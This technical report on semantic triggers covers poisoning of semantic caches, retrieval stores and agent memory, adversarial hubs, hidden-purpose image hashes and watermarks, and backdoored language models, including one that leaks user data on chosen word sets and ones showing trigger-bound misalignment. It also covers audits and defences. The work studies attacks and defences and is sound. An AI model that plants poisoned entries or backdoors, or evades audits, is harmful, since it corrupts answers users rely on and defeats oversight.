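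Alibaba's cache deletes entries after ten seconds by default, so an attacker would have to keep renewing a poisoned entry. Wu, Wang and colleagues estimate that keeping one in place for a day would take about 8,600 queries and cost about 90 US cents. That many near-identical queries from one account would be easy to notice, but an attacker could spread them over several accounts. After the researchers reported the problem, Alibaba confirmed the risk and agreed to add a warning to its documentation. AWS and Azure were still investigating.

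### Why ordinary language is harder to filter

Zhang, Yao and colleagues tested filters against three kinds of planted entries, with about 800 of each. One kind came from CacheAttack and another from the plain-language method. For the third, they disguised the steering content more carefully and kept each request about as long as an ordinary question. The table shows what share of planted entries each filter blocked when set to reject about 5% of valid matches. The last row shows how often an entry delivered a poisoned answer without a filter.

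| Filter | CacheAttack | Plain language | Short and disguised |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reject text that a language model finds surprising | 42.5% | 2.4% | 4.6% |
| Raise the cosine threshold | 95.5% | 37.2% | 24.0% |
| Require three embedding models to agree | 98.6% | 36.1% | 31.3% |
| Erase parts of the text and look for harmful content | 100% | 45.4% | 30.0% |
| Ask a language model whether the match is valid | 100% | 69.5% | 72.3% |
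| *Poisoned answers delivered without a filter* | *91.6%* | *80.2%* | *30.0%* |

A filter that rejected matches at random would block about 5% of the planted entries. The first filter blocked slightly fewer on both kinds of readable text, because the planted requests were no more surprising than genuine ones. The fourth filter looks for harmful content, but a request that leads to a wrong fact about a mountain contains nothing harmful. Asking a language model worked best of the five, but it took 4.4 seconds per match, which removes much of the benefit of caching.

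CacheAttack's entries were much easier to stop. Raising the threshold blocked 95.5% of them while rejecting only about one valid match in 20. This weakens the argument that locality makes such attacks unavoidable, though an attacker who expected a stricter threshold could search for a closer match. The two studies share several authors, so the second isn't an independent check of the first.

The disguised entries were less effective even without a filter, when only 30.0% of them delivered a poisoned answer. The added content has to change the language model's answer while barely moving the embedding. Newer defences, such as Deletion Gain and LaCache, try to exploit the difficulty of doing both.

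Wu, Wang and colleagues found a similar pattern with three publicly available detectors of malicious prompts. When at least two had to agree, the detectors caught 95% of the requests that openly ordered the model to ignore the question, but only 34% of the plainly worded requests and none of those that supplied false background information. A filter's success against obvious attacks is therefore weak evidence of how it will perform against readable ones.

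### Planted documents and memories

Many services use embeddings to fetch documents for a language model to read before it answers, a method called retrieval-augmented generation. An attacker can try to influence the answers to chosen questions by planting a document whose embedding is close to the questions' embeddings. An attacker can do the same to an agent's memory, where the agent looks up records of earlier tasks. Zhang, Yao and colleagues cite *PoisonedRAG* as an example of the first attack and *AgentPoison* as an example of the second.

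The trigger is similar in all three cases, but what happens after a match differs.

| Store | What the attacker must do | What happens after a match |
|---|---|---|
| Document collection | Get a document into the collection | A language model reads it, usually with other documents, and writes an answer |
| Agent's memory | Get a false record into the memory | The agent reads the record and decides what to do |
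| Semantic cache | Send a request that produces a harmful answer | The user gets the stored answer |

The language model has a chance to reject a planted document each time it is fetched. If the document is fetched for 80% of the relevant questions and misleads the model half of those times, 40% of the questions get a wrong answer. With a cache, the model can refuse only when the attacker plants the entry, and the attacker can try again with different wording. Once the harmful answer is stored, the cache returns it for every matching question, which would be 80% of the relevant questions in this example.

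On the other hand, forcing a match may be harder in a cache than in a document collection. A planted document only has to outrank other documents, while a planted cache entry also has to pass the similarity threshold. The cache entry may also expire within seconds, whereas a document can stay in a collection for years.

*SentAttack* (2026) describes an attack on retrieval that works with whole, readable sentences and uses a surrogate for a search model the attacker can't inspect. An operator who uses the same embedding model for a cache and a document search should test both, because a wording that doesn't pass the cache's threshold may still rank high in the search.

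### One item that matches many queries

An attacker can build a hub that is the nearest match for many unrelated queries. *Adversarial Hubness in Multi-Modal Retrieval* (2024) compared engineered hubs with natural ones in searches across text, images and sound. In a collection of captioned photographs, one engineered hub ranked first for 21,136 queries, while the strongest natural hub ranked first for 102. The gap depended heavily on the data and the model. In the most resistant case, with photographs of birds, the engineered hub ranked first 1.9 times as often as the natural one.

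Text-to-image search may be especially vulnerable because genuine matches can have low scores. In vLLM Semantic Router, for example, genuine matches score only up to about 0.17, so a planted image that scored 0.25 against most phrases would outrank nearly every genuine image and easily pass the suggested threshold.

A high threshold limits how much a hub can capture. Suppose one stored item matches N queries at a threshold of τ, and let m be the average cosine between pairs of those queries. Then

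m ≥ (Nτ² − 1)/(N − 1)

The item's cosines with the N queries add up to at least Nτ. This total can't exceed the length of the sum of the N unit-length query embeddings, and the square of that length is N + N(N − 1)m. Together, these facts give the bound, which is close to τ² when N is large.

At a threshold of 0.8, the queries a single hub captures must therefore have an average cosine of at least about 0.64 with one another. At 0.9, the minimum is 0.81. If the bank's customers ask about many different things and the embedding model gives unrelated questions cosines of around 0.2, no single entry can match most of the traffic. If the model gives unrelated questions cosines of 0.7 or more, this limit doesn't rule out a hub that matches nearly everything at 0.8. An operator can estimate the risk by averaging the cosines between random pairs of real queries. The limit applies to triggers with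 a threshold, not to searches that always return the nearest items.

To tell planted hubs from popular items, the operator should count the irrelevant queries that each item matches rather than all its matches. In the bird photographs, a natural hub could match 100 queries, of which 28 were relevant on average, whereas every match of a planted hub is wrong. Comparing the embedding search with a keyword search can also help. *Adversarial Hubness Detector* (2026) notes that an item tuned for semantic similarity may not dominate a keyword search.

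### What an operator's own test should report

A single success rate can't show whether the matching rule or the language model stopped an attack. *LaCache* (Liang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) first measures the share of planting requests that make the model write the harmful answer, then the share of those entries that the victim's question matches. Multiplying the two shares gives the success rate for the whole attack. The table shows invented results for the bank.

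| Stage | Count | Rate |
|---|---|---|
| Requests sent to plant a harmful answer | 200 | |
| Model wrote the harmful answer | 120 | 60% of requests |
| Victim's question matched the entry | 90 | 75% of harmful answers |
| Harmful answer delivered | 90 | 45% of requests |

If the bank reported only the 75%, the attack would look more successful than it was. Reporting only the 45% would hide the fact that the matching rule had let most of the harmful entries through, and a future language model that refused fewer requests could raise the total to 75%. These measures don't have standard names. Liang and colleagues use "injection success rate" for the first stage alone, while Zhang, Liu and colleagues use the same term for the share of victims' questions that receive a harmful response, so multiplying their figure by the hit rate would count the match twice.

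"Black box" is just as ambiguous. In the CacheAttack and plain-language studies, a black-box attacker doesn't know the embedding model. In the LaCache study, a black-box attacker can access the embedding model and the indexing method but not the language model's internals. The operator should therefore list what the test attacker knew, including the threshold and the likely wording of customers' questions. Testing with the cache's actual embedding model shows the worst case, and repeating the test with several surrogate models shows how much keeping the model secret reduces the attack's success.

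The report should also state how many attempts were made on the attacker's own computer and how many on the service, because the operator can count or limit only the latter. Even a 5% success rate per attempt gives an attacker with 20 independent attempts a 64% chance of planting at least one harmful answer. Repeated trials with one victim's question are less informative than trials with many different questions, so the operator should report the number of questions tested as well as the total number of trials.

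The store should contain realistic entries during the test, because genuine questions compete with planted ones. The operator should remove each planted entry after its trial so that it can't affect the next one. The test also needs a control in which the harmful request enters the cache without the text added to force a match. If a victim's question matches that entry too, the embedding model or the threshold already lets unlike inputs match, and the operator should fix that before measuring what an attacker can add.

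## Checking for secret triggers built in by the designer

The designer of a trigger can choose in advance which inputs fire it and keep the choice secret, while an outside attacker has to search for them. Some designers disclose that they have done this. For example, a company may watermark the text its language model writes so that it can later recognise the text as its own. Users know that the watermark exists, but only someone with the company's secret key can detect it. Other designers may say nothing, and an auditor then has to look for a trigger without knowing what fires it or whether there is one.

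### Semantic watermarks

SemStamp (Hou, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) marks text one sentence at a time. It uses the random hyperplanes of locality-sensitive hashing (LSH) to divide the embedding space into regions, so three hyperplanes make eight regions. A secret key and the region of the previous sentence together determine which regions are permitted for the next one. The language model writes candidate sentences until the embedding of one falls in a permitted region. If a quarter of the regions are permitted and the candidates spread evenly across all regions, this takes four tries per sentence on average. It takes more when the context leaves little choice about what to say next, because the candidates then tend to fall in the same few regions.

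To test a text, the detector uses the key to count the sentences in permitted regions. Let n be the number of sentences, k the number in permitted regions and γ (gamma) the share of regions that the key permits. Then

z = (k − γn) / √(γ(1 − γ)n)

The numerator is the number of permitted sentences beyond what chance would produce, and the denominator is its standard deviation. With 20 sentences and γ = 0.25, chance would put 5 in permitted regions, with a standard deviation of 1.94. If the detector finds 15, z is 10/1.94, or 5.2.

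The exact probability that 15 or more of 20 sentences are permitted by chance is about 1 in 260,000. The normal curve, which is a poor approximation for so few sentences, gives about 1 in 8 million. If a website tested ten million texts written by people, it would wrongly label about 38 of them as machine-written, compared with about one predicted by the normal curve. Even the exact figure assumes that sentences fall into regions independently, although sentences on one topic have similar embeddings. Short texts give much weaker evidence, since all the sentences in a five-sentence text would be permitted by chance once in 1,024 texts.

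Many other watermarks favour a secret set of words, so paraphrasing weakens them by replacing those words. Hou and colleagues reported that SemStamp survived paraphrasing better than one such watermark, because a reworded sentence often stays in the same region. SemStamp also rejects candidate sentences that lie very close to a hyperplane, since a small change of wording could move them across it.

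The strength of the surviving mark depends on the probability s that a reworded sentence stays in its region. Rewording one sentence can also change which regions the key permits for the next one, so a sentence is certain to keep its mark only if it and the sentence before it both stay in their regions. If they do so independently, the probability that both stay is s². If the sentence otherwise lands in a permitted region only by chance, with probability γ, the expected share of permitted sentences is s² + (1 − s²)γ. The table gives the results for 20 sentences, all permitted before the paraphrase, with γ = 0.25.

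| Chance that a reworded sentence stays in its region | Expected number of permitted sentences | z |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 20.0 | 7.7 |
| 90% | 17.2 | 6.3 |
| 80% | 14.6 | 5.0 |
| 50% | 8.8 | 1.9 |

The mark therefore stays clear if a paraphrase moves one sentence in five across a region boundary, but nearly disappears if it moves half of them. Merging or reordering sentences weakens the mark further, because it breaks the link between each sentence and the one before. A successor, *k-SemStamp* (2024), replaces the random hyperplanes with regions built around clusters of similar sentences, so a boundary is less likely to separate a sentence from its paraphrases.

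Someone without the key sees ordinary sentences and can't repeat the count. If the designer hadn't declared the watermark, an outsider would have little reason to suspect it.

### A second purpose in an image hash

A perceptual hash can also have a hidden purpose. Jain, Creţu and colleagues (2023), in *Deep perceptual hashing algorithms with hidden dual purpose*, consider a government that requires messaging services to scan pictures on users' devices. The hash's supplier sets the matching threshold, can add a few pictures to the list of illegal ones and receives matching pictures. Officially, the hash finds copies of listed pictures, but the supplier also wants it to find new photographs of one particular person.

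The researchers trained ten ordinary hashes to detect copies. They trained ten others to detect copies and also to give similar embeddings to different photographs of a target person. Each of these had its own target, with 100 photographs of that person for training. The training also kept the embeddings of other people's photographs apart, even when two photographs showed the same person, so that the hash wouldn't become a general face recogniser. The table gives the median results.

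| Test | Ordinary hash | Dual-purpose hash |
|---|---|---|
| Altered copies found | 49.5% | 49.3% |
| Share of copy matches that were correct | 90.2% | 90.7% |
| New photographs of the target matched | 1.2% | 67.2% |
| New photographs of other people matched to earlier ones of the same person | 1.1% | 0.5% |

The face matching does nothing until the list contains a code similar to the target's, but the supplier doesn't need to add a photograph of the target. Training had made the codes of the target's photographs so similar that one average code worked almost as well as all 100. Using the forced-match method of Struppek and colleagues, the researchers altered a picture of a dog, which stood in for an illegal picture, until its code was almost the same as this average. The altered picture looked nearly the same as the original, and with it on the list the hash still matched 67.2% of new photographs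 of the target. A hash could therefore pass every test before release and start matching the target's face later, after what looks like a routine update to the list.

Ordinary tests miss the second purpose. The hash detects copies as well as before, and in a test with photographs of randomly chosen people, it matches faces slightly less often than an ordinary hash does. Activity inside the network looks similar for pictures with and without faces. An auditor who inspects the list sees what appears to be one more illegal picture.

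Counting false matches doesn't reveal the second purpose either. The researchers ran 1.4 million harmless pictures, about 17% of them with faces, against a list of a million entries. The dual-purpose hashes wrongly matched a median of 2,774.0 pictures per million before the target's photographs were added to the list and 2,774.3 afterwards. The ordinary hashes wrongly matched slightly more, at 2,873.

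Tightening the threshold, the usual response to worries about false matches, does little against a planted match. With a threshold strict enough to make 99% of copy matches correct, the dual-purpose hashes found only 32.3% of altered copies but still matched 65.5% of new photographs of the target, because the codes of those photographs lie very close to the planted one. Reducing the embeddings to 256 bits with random hyperplanes didn't help, as the hashes still matched 66.2%. A single hash trained for ten targets matched 51.3%.

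The hidden search is imprecise, however. In the face test, only about half of the pictures that matched a target showed that person, and the hashes wrongly matched 83 of every million photographs of other people. At that rate, a service that scanned a billion photographs of people a day would send the supplier about 83,000 wrong ones daily, though the supplier could probably discard most of them with ordinary face recognition software. Apple's rule of revealing nothing before about 30 matches would have protected someone with a few pictures of the target, but at a match rate of 67.2%, an account with about 45 such pictures would probably reach the limit.

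Testing the hash with the target's own photographs would expose the second purpose at once, and Jain and colleagues don't claim that this purpose is undetectable. But an auditor may not know who the target is. If the auditor tries photographs of 10,000 people chosen at random from a population of 50 million, the chance of including any given target is 1 in 5,000. Photographs of people a government might want to find, such as journalists and opposition politicians, would make a better test set.

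### Written conditions and learned conditions

A designer can hide a condition in a language model too. Zeng, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *MirageBackdoor*, describe a backdoor that makes a model give a chosen wrong answer when the input contains something close to a trigger phrase. They define closeness with an explicit test, in which a separate embedding model computes the cosine between the input and the phrase. The trigger counts as active if

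(1 + cos)/2 ≥ 0.9

This formula converts cosines from a scale of −1 to 1 to a scale of 0 to 1, so a cosine of 0.6 becomes 0.8 and a cosine of 0 becomes 0.5. The threshold of 0.9 corresponds to a cosine of only 0.8, which accepts inputs within about 37 degrees of the phrase. An auditor who took 0.9 for a cosine would expect a limit of 26 degrees and underestimate the size of the region. Anyone who reports a similarity threshold should say which scale it uses.

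If a program ran the cosine test on every message, an auditor could read the threshold in its code and calculate which inputs would pass. But someone who downloads a backdoored model gets only its weights, the numbers adjusted in training, and the threshold doesn't appear in them. The test describes which inputs the designer wanted to count as triggers. The model's response to any other input depends on how its training generalised.

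The learned behaviour can easily differ from the written rule. In one test, Zeng and colleagues added a phrase to maths questions and counted how often the model gave the attacker's chosen answer. It did so for 93.7% of questions with the trained phrase, "How do you think", and for 90.3% with "What is your opinion". A long maths question that ends in one of these phrases is mostly about maths, so the cosine similarity between its embedding and that of the phrase alone is probably well below 0.8. These inputs might not count as triggers under a literal reading of the written rule.

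### How wide a learned condition is

Saxena (2026), in *Semantic Containment as a Fundamental Property of Emergent Misalignment*, tested how models respond when a learned trigger is reworded. The models had been trained on harmful advice, which can cause emergent misalignment, where a model also gives harmful answers on unrelated subjects. In one experiment, every training request told the model to start its response with "it looks like a duck". Saxena then asked the model open-ended questions, such as what it would do as world leader, and had a second language model judge the answers.

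| Phrase in the instruction | Misaligned answers |
|---|---|
| "it looks like a duck" (used in training) | 17.5% |
| "it quacks like a duck" | 23.8% |
| "it walks like a duck" | 17.5% |
| "it's probably a duck" | 15.0% |
| No such instruction | Near zero |

The condition clearly covers more than the trained phrase, but the evidence that "quacks" works better is weak. Saxena reports 400 answers per condition, but the four percentages correspond to 14, 19, 14 and 12 answers out of 80, which suggests this experiment was smaller. With 80 answers each, chance could easily explain the difference between 14 and 19. The condition may also extend beyond ducks. All four phrases mention a duck, so a test with "it looks like a horse" would help show whether the model responds to the animal or to any odd instruction about how to begin.

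The trigger was narrower in another condition, where the model was trained with an instruction to write the response between two tags. It gave misaligned answers in 21.8% of cases with the original instruction, in 10% to 11% when Saxena reworded it, and in less than 0.2% without it. In a third condition, a model trained on risky financial advice gave misaligned answers in 40% of cases with the trigger and still did so in 16% without it.

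None of these models had seen harmless examples without the trigger during training. Saxena concludes that a model can confine bad behaviour to a condition without learning from the contrast between harmful and harmless examples. A phrase that happens to appear in every harmful example could therefore become a trigger by accident, so an auditor who finds a hidden condition can't conclude from that alone that someone planted it.

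Experiments on image generators show in more detail where a learned condition stops applying. *Semantic-level Backdoor Attack against Text-to-Image Diffusion Models* tested a backdoor that responds to a whole scene, such as a cat chasing a butterfly in a garden. It fired on all 100 new rewordings of the scene. The researchers then tried prompts that left out parts of the scene or described a similar one. The table gives the results for two widely used generators, Stable Diffusion 1.5 and Stable Diffusion XL, and the average similarity between each kind of prompt and the full scene.

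| Prompt | Similarity, version 1.5 | Backdoor fired, version 1.5 | Similarity, XL | Backdoor fired, XL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Subject missing | 0.66 | 7.0% | 0.91 | 37.8% |
| Action missing | 0.76 | 14.5% | 0.93 | 13.4% |
| Object missing | 0.72 | 3.0% | 0.89 | 0.0% |
| Setting missing | 0.73 | 17.8% | 0.92 | 30.0% |
| Two parts missing | 0.72 | 0.0% | 0.89 | 2.0% |
| Similar scene | 0.68 | 6.2% | 0.91 | 8.0% |
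| Unrelated | 0.19 | 0.0% | 0.78 | 0.0% |

No single similarity threshold matches these results. In version 1.5, prompts missing the object fired the backdoor 3.0% of the time, those missing the setting 17.8%, and those missing any two parts 0.0%, although all three groups had an average similarity of 0.72 or 0.73. Yet complete rewordings with similarities as low as 0.65 fired it. The learned region is therefore not a cone around a reference example, and an auditor can't tell from a prompt's distance to a suspected trigger whether it will fire the backdoor.

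Training can greatly change the range of prompts that fire the backdoor. In version 1.5, 78% of sentence fragments that described only part of the scene fired it when the designer did nothing to prevent false triggers. After training that discouraged this, 3% did. But those test fragments resembled the ones used in training, and newly written prompts with one part missing fired the backdoor more often, in up to 17.8% of cases. A designer who tests only near misses like those used in training will therefore underestimate the range of prompts that fire it.

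### Topics, single words and combinations of words

Das and colleagues compared backdoors that respond to a topic with backdoors that respond to particular tokens. They trained the language model Llama-2-7b-chat to speak badly or well of abortion, OpenAI or Joe Biden. Another language model then scored the negativity of Llama's answers from 0 to 1. Before this training, Llama's answers scored 0.13.

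Backdoors meant to make answers more negative scored 0.17 to 0.22 on average when triggered by tokens and 0.21 to 0.48 when triggered by a topic, depending on the training method. The topic triggers' advantage comes mostly from one method, which used text written by the more capable model GPT-4. The other topic methods used the original model's own text and scored 0.21 to 0.29. Backdoors meant to make answers more positive had almost no effect, with average scores of 0.11 to 0.15. Das and colleagues suggest that the original model was already positive and that further praise was harder to train.

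The comparison measures how strongly a backdoor acts on its topic, but not how much it affects other topics. Most of the altered models lost little knowledge, as measured by multiple-choice questions on 57 subjects. Such questions don't measure tone, so a model that had become hostile about everything could have scored well on both tests. Some of the token triggers would also fire constantly in ordinary use. For example, the trigger "balance" appears in a large share of a bank's messages.

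A designer can narrow a condition by requiring several words at once. Zhang and Pei (2026), in *Your LLM Agent Can Leak Your Data*, describe a backdoored agent that sends a user's stored details to an outsider when a message contains every word in a chosen set. Each set has one to five words, which can appear anywhere in the message. One set is OBS, Twitch and RTMP, terms people use when they ask for help with live streaming. Zhang and Pei call these triggers semantic, but the rule they state depends on particular words, so a paraphrase without those words shouldn't satisfy it, though the trained model may still respond to such a paraphrase.

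Adding words narrows the condition less than it would if words appeared independently, because words from the same field tend to occur together. If three words each appeared independently in 1% of messages, all three would appear together in one message in a million. But if a fifth of the messages with the first word also contained the second, and a third of those contained the third, all three would appear in about one message in 1,500. At a service with a million messages a day, the condition would then be met nearly 700 times a day instead of once.

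### What an auditor can test

An auditor who suspects that a topic is a trigger should try it in many wordings, and each wording many times. If a trigger produces a bad answer 17.5% of the time, a single trial will miss it more than four times out of five. A 95% chance of seeing a bad answer takes 16 trials at that rate, and 29 trials if the rate is 10%.

Testing neighbouring topics gives the auditor a baseline, because hostile answers about one politician mean little until the auditor has asked the same questions about others. It can also reveal a condition that the auditor has only partly guessed. In Stable Diffusion XL, the backdoor fired on 30% of prompts with the setting missing. In this respect, a condition based on meaning is easier to find than a secret password, because a near miss on a password has no effect.

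Combinations of words are harder to cover. A field with 1,000 technical terms has about 166 million possible sets of three. Because the words can appear anywhere in a message, one message with 100 terms tests 161,700 sets at once. Covering every set of three would take at least 1,028 such messages, and covering every set of five would take at least about 110,000. This works only if the model still reacts when the trigger words are scattered among the rest, and the other words might dilute them too much.

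Automatic detectors may not help much. The study of image generators tested four detectors that check individual prompts for signs of a backdoor. The table shows how often they raised an alarm, first with an unaltered generator and then with backdoored ones.

| Detector | Unaltered generator | Backdoor triggered by a scene | Strongest result against an older attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| NaviT2I | 9.8% | 12.0% | 100% |
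| UFID | 18.7% | 20.1% | 85.8% |
| T2IShield, single prompts | 11.4% | 25.8% | 96.7% |
| T2IShield, groups of prompts | 5.4% | 2.0% | 69.9% |

Three of the four detection methods did little or no better on the scene backdoor than on a generator with no backdoor. The number of objects in the hidden output contributed to this, along with the meaning-based trigger. When the output showed a single object instead of several, the two versions of T2IShield caught 100% and 98% of cases.

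Comparing a suspect model with a trusted one can work better. Das and colleagues tested CleanGen, which runs a second model alongside the suspect one and replaces words that the suspect model favours far more strongly than the second model does. It brought the biased answers close to normal with little loss of knowledge, but it needs about twice the computing power and a second model known to be clean. They also tested CROW, which retrains the suspect model without a second one. CROW left much of the strongest negative bias in place and noticeably lowered scores on the knowledge questions.

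If a trigger uses a list, the auditor has to test the list as well as the hash or embedding model, and test again after every change. The auditor can keep a fixed collection of pictures or questions and record each one's nearest entry before and after an update, then look more closely at any new entry that is a hub. The auditor should also group false matches by entry. A few hundred false matches spread over a million entries look like ordinary error, but if dozens of them point to one entry and show the same person, the hash is matching that person's face. This check requires access to the matched pictures. The auditor should also record who submitted each entry and when.

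The designer's training records can reveal a trigger that doesn't show up in the model's outputs. Zeng and colleagues' backdoor required altering only 5% of the training examples. An auditor who read 100 examples chosen at random, and could recognise an altered one, would have a 0.6% chance of missing them all. The auditor could also train a new copy from the same data and compare the two models. Small differences are normal because training involves random choices, but a matching ability present in only one model would need an explanation.

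### What black-box tests can't exclude

In a black-box test, the auditor sends inputs and sees only the outputs. If 300,000 ordinary messages produce no hidden behaviour, and a trigger would have caused visible behaviour every time, then fewer than about 1 in 100,000 ordinary messages contain the trigger (at 95% confidence). The test therefore limits the estimated rate of accidental triggering, but it provides almost no information about the risk from someone who knows the trigger and sends it deliberately.

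A designer can make the condition so narrow that nobody will find it by trying inputs. There are about 2 × 10²⁸ strings of 20 letters. An auditor who tested a million per second for a century would have less than one chance in a trillion of finding a particular one. Conditions based on meaning are usually wider, but the auditor still has to think of the right person, topic or scene. Black-box tests also can't show what the trigger will do after the next change to its list.

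An auditor's report should name the wordings, topics, people and list version tested, and shouldn't claim that the system has no hidden trigger. Training records provide stronger evidence, but only if they belong to the model people use. The operator can at least compare cryptographic hashes to confirm that the auditor and the users have the same file.

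## Hardening the trigger and deciding whether it is fit for use

Most defences for a semantic cache reject doubtful matches and have the language model write a fresh answer instead. If the defence wrongly rejects a valid match, the bank only has to call the model once more, so some mistakes are acceptable. The same approach would weaken a block list, because there the attacker wants the trigger not to fire. A block list should send doubtful matches to a slower check or a reviewer.

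### Salts, perplexity filters and separate caches

The easiest defence to add is a salt, a secret string that the cache adds to every question, stored or new, before computing its embedding. An attacker who doesn't know the salt has to search for a match with a surrogate model using slightly different text from what the cache embeds. In CacheAttack's original tests, a random salt of five tokens cut the hit rate by at most 21.0 percentage points in GPTCache and 10.8 points in the cache that requires equal codes. The hit rate in GPTCache had been above 80%, so most attacks there still worked.

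Zhang, Yao and colleagues blocked every CacheAttack entry by combining a salt with a threshold strict enough to reject 5% of valid matches. The threshold alone blocked 95.5%. The salt helped more against plain-language entries, raising the share blocked from 37.2% to 61.4%. But a poisoned entry that contains the victim's question remains similar to it when both have the same salt in front. A salt takes almost no computing time, although changing it means re-embedding every stored question and resetting the threshold.

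A perplexity filter rejects text that a language model finds surprising. For a text of n tokens,

perplexity = exp(−(log p₁ + log p₂ + … + log pₙ)/n)

where each p is the probability that the model gave to a token after reading the ones before it. If every token had a probability of 1/50, the perplexity would be 50. The strings that an automated search produces often score far higher than ordinary questions. The filter can check each entry once, before the cache stores it, and then adds no delay to later hits.

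Fluent poisoned entries easily pass a perplexity filter, and an attacker can also make the automated search prefer less surprising strings. Liang and colleagues tested the filter against attacks that did this. For CacheAttack, it reduced the share of planted harmful answers that matched from 80% to 65%. For an attack that kept the victim's question and added an optimised prefix, the share fell only from 95% to 93%. The filter may also reject misspelled questions from honest customers, such as "How do I cancle a Zele paymet?"

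Giving each user a separate cache, one of the remedies for timing leaks, also stops a planted entry from reaching anyone else, however well the attacker has worded it. But it loses the hits that customers would have shared. Sharing only the answers that staff have loaded keeps much of the saving when most questions are common ones. This is probably the best first step for the bank, because a customer's request can then never write to the shared store.

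### Deleting part of the stored question

A bank that does share answers generated for customers needs a way to recognise poisoned entries. In September 2026, Zhang, Yao and colleagues proposed a method based on how these entries are built. A poisoned entry usually contains a version of the victim's question plus extra content that steers the answer. Deleting the extra content should make the remaining text more similar to the victim's question, whereas deleting part of a genuine rewording usually makes it less similar.

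For a stored question k and a new question q, the defence computes

Deletion Gain = highest cos(E(s), E(q)) − cos(E(k), E(q))

where E is the embedding model and s is any of the shortened versions of k that the cache tries. A clearly positive value is suspicious, but polite phrases also produce one. The defence therefore adds an Answer Check, which looks for signs that the deleted words influenced the stored answer. The table compares a poisoned entry with an honest one.

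| | Poisoned entry | Honest entry |
|---|---|---|
| New question | "What is the death date of Samuel Blackwell?" | "Which English word, as found in a dictionary, is the longest?" |
| Stored question | "What date did Samuel Blackwell die, 1945?" | "Please tell me. what is the longest english word in the dictionary" |
| Deleted text | "1945" | "Please tell me." |
| Similarity before deletion | 0.974 | 0.939 |
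| Similarity after deletion | 0.996 | 0.986 |
| Deleted words that reappear in the stored answer | 1945 | None |
| Decision | Refuse the match | Serve the stored answer |

For both entries, the gain from the deletion far exceeds the defence's limits, which are below 0.003. Only the poisoned one also fails the Answer Check, because its stored answer repeats the year, which the new question doesn't mention. An entry can also fail this check if deleting the words makes its stored question much less similar to its stored answer.

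The steering content's starting point is unknown, so the cache uses many pieces of the stored question. It cuts the question into four equal segments and, separately, into two-word segments, then embeds every run of neighbouring segments. Sixteen segments give 135 pieces. The cache does this when it stores the entry, so checking a hit takes only 0.02 to 0.12 milliseconds. Each entry takes 11 to 104 kilobytes of storage, so a million would need 11 to 104 gigabytes, compared with 4.1 gigabytes for a million full embeddings of 1,024 numbers.

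With limits set to reject 5% of valid matches, the defence blocked 98.2% of CacheAttack's entries, 95.6% of the plain-language ones and 82.0% of the short, disguised ones. For a bank that could accept losing only 1% of valid matches, it would block 57.9% of the disguised entries. At the 5% setting, the 82.0% figure fell to 70.5% with MiniLM as the embedding model and to 65.4% on a different collection of questions.

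Zhang, Yao and colleagues then tried five attacks adapted to the defence. Delivery here means that the victim's question returned the attacker's answer.

| How the attacker adapted | Delivered without the defence | Delivered with the defence |
|---|---|---|
| Put the steering content after the question | 42.0% | 0.0% |
| Scattered it through the question | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Repeated it in several places | 40.5% | 0.5% |
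| Rewrote entries after seeing their Deletion Gain scores | 26.2% | 2.5% |
| Optimised an added string, knowing the victim's exact words | 58.7% | 8.7% |

Scattering the content made it harder to delete, but the language model then stopped giving the wrong answer. Rewriting got many entries past the defence, but few of those carried a poisoned answer. A longer search might do better. The attacker had only two rounds of rewriting, and among the candidates that matched the victim's question, the share that both passed the defence and delivered the wrong answer rose from about 0.11% in the first to 0.37% in the second.

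The defence could fail in a real system for two reasons. First, some caches build the stored question from only the last message of a conversation, so an attacker could put the steering content in an earlier message, where the deletions would miss it. Including everything the user wrote would fix this. Second, the search for repeated words recognises only unaccented Latin letters and digits, and ignores a list of common English words, so an operator whose customers write in Chinese or Arabic would have to adapt it.

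### Checking names, numbers and dates separately

Deletion Gain is meant to detect added text, so it isn't designed for an honest question that differs from a stored one only in its year or product. *Conversational Query Engine for Mixed-Modality Heterogeneous Enterprise Data Sources* (Rathore, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) describes a cache at PayPal that handles these cases with separate checks. Analysts use it to ask about business figures. Questions about the same figure for the first quarter of 2024 and the first quarter of 2025 often have a cosine similarity above 0.95, as do questions about "revenue growth" and "revenue decline".

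The cache treats embedding similarity as a first filter. A match must then pass four more checks:

- The questions name the same measures, regions and periods.
- They ask for the same kind of analysis, such as a single figure or a comparison.
- They have the same polarity, so growth doesn't match decline.
- The stored answer is still fresh enough, which matters for questions about "current" or "latest" data.

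If any check fails, the system answers the question from scratch. Before the comparison, it uses a list of more than 150 synonyms to convert different names for the same thing into one standard form, because the checks would otherwise reject many valid matches.

Rathore and colleagues tested the cache on 200 questions, of which 54 should have matched a stored question and 146 should not have. All 146 passed the embedding filter, but the extra checks rejected them. The cache found 47 of the 54 valid matches, or 87.0%. The seven it missed scored too low on embedding similarity, so the extra checks rejected no valid matches in this test. The checks added about 20 milliseconds, while a cache hit saved about three seconds.

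Finding zero false hits is encouraging but not conclusive. If the 146 tests were independent, the true error rate could still be as high as about 2% (at 95% confidence). But the 146 questions were variations on only 38 originals, and counting each original as one test raises the limit to 7.6%. The engineers also wrote the questions to contain the kinds of difference that their checks are designed to detect, and ordinary traffic may contain other kinds.

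Requiring every check to pass can reject many valid matches. If four checks each wrongly rejected 3% of valid matches, independently of one another, only 0.97⁴, or 88.5%, would pass all four. A bank could begin by checking for the differences that do the most harm when missed, such as debit versus credit cards, different amounts of money, and "cancel" versus "confirm". These checks compare only the questions, so a match can pass all of them and still return a wrong stored answer.

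### Comparing the start of a fresh answer

LaCache (Liang et al., August 2026) checks a stored answer before serving it. When a new question matches a stored one, a language model writes the first 20 tokens of a fresh answer, about 15 words. The cache compares their embedding with that of the stored answer's first 20 tokens and serves the stored answer only if the two are similar enough. Otherwise the model finishes the fresh answer, reusing the tokens already written where it can. An attacker who plants a request can choose its wording but can't control how the model begins its reply to the victim's question.

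Liang and colleagues prove that this works under two assumptions. Let d be the distance between two embeddings, y the genuine answer and y* the attacker's answer. Let n be the length in tokens of the shorter answer and k the number of tokens compared. The constants C and ε (epsilon) lie between 0 and 1, and δ₂ is the distance beyond which two texts should count as different.

- Semantic separability: the two answers differ clearly in meaning, so d(y, y*) > δ₂/C.
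- Prefix coherency: the openings differ nearly as much as the full answers, so the distance between the first k tokens of each is greater than ε^(n−k) × d(y, y*).

If both assumptions hold and k > n − ⌊log_ε C⌋ (the brackets mean rounding down), LaCache detects the attack with probability at least 1 − p₂. Here p₂ is the largest chance that the check accepts two texts more than δ₂ apart.

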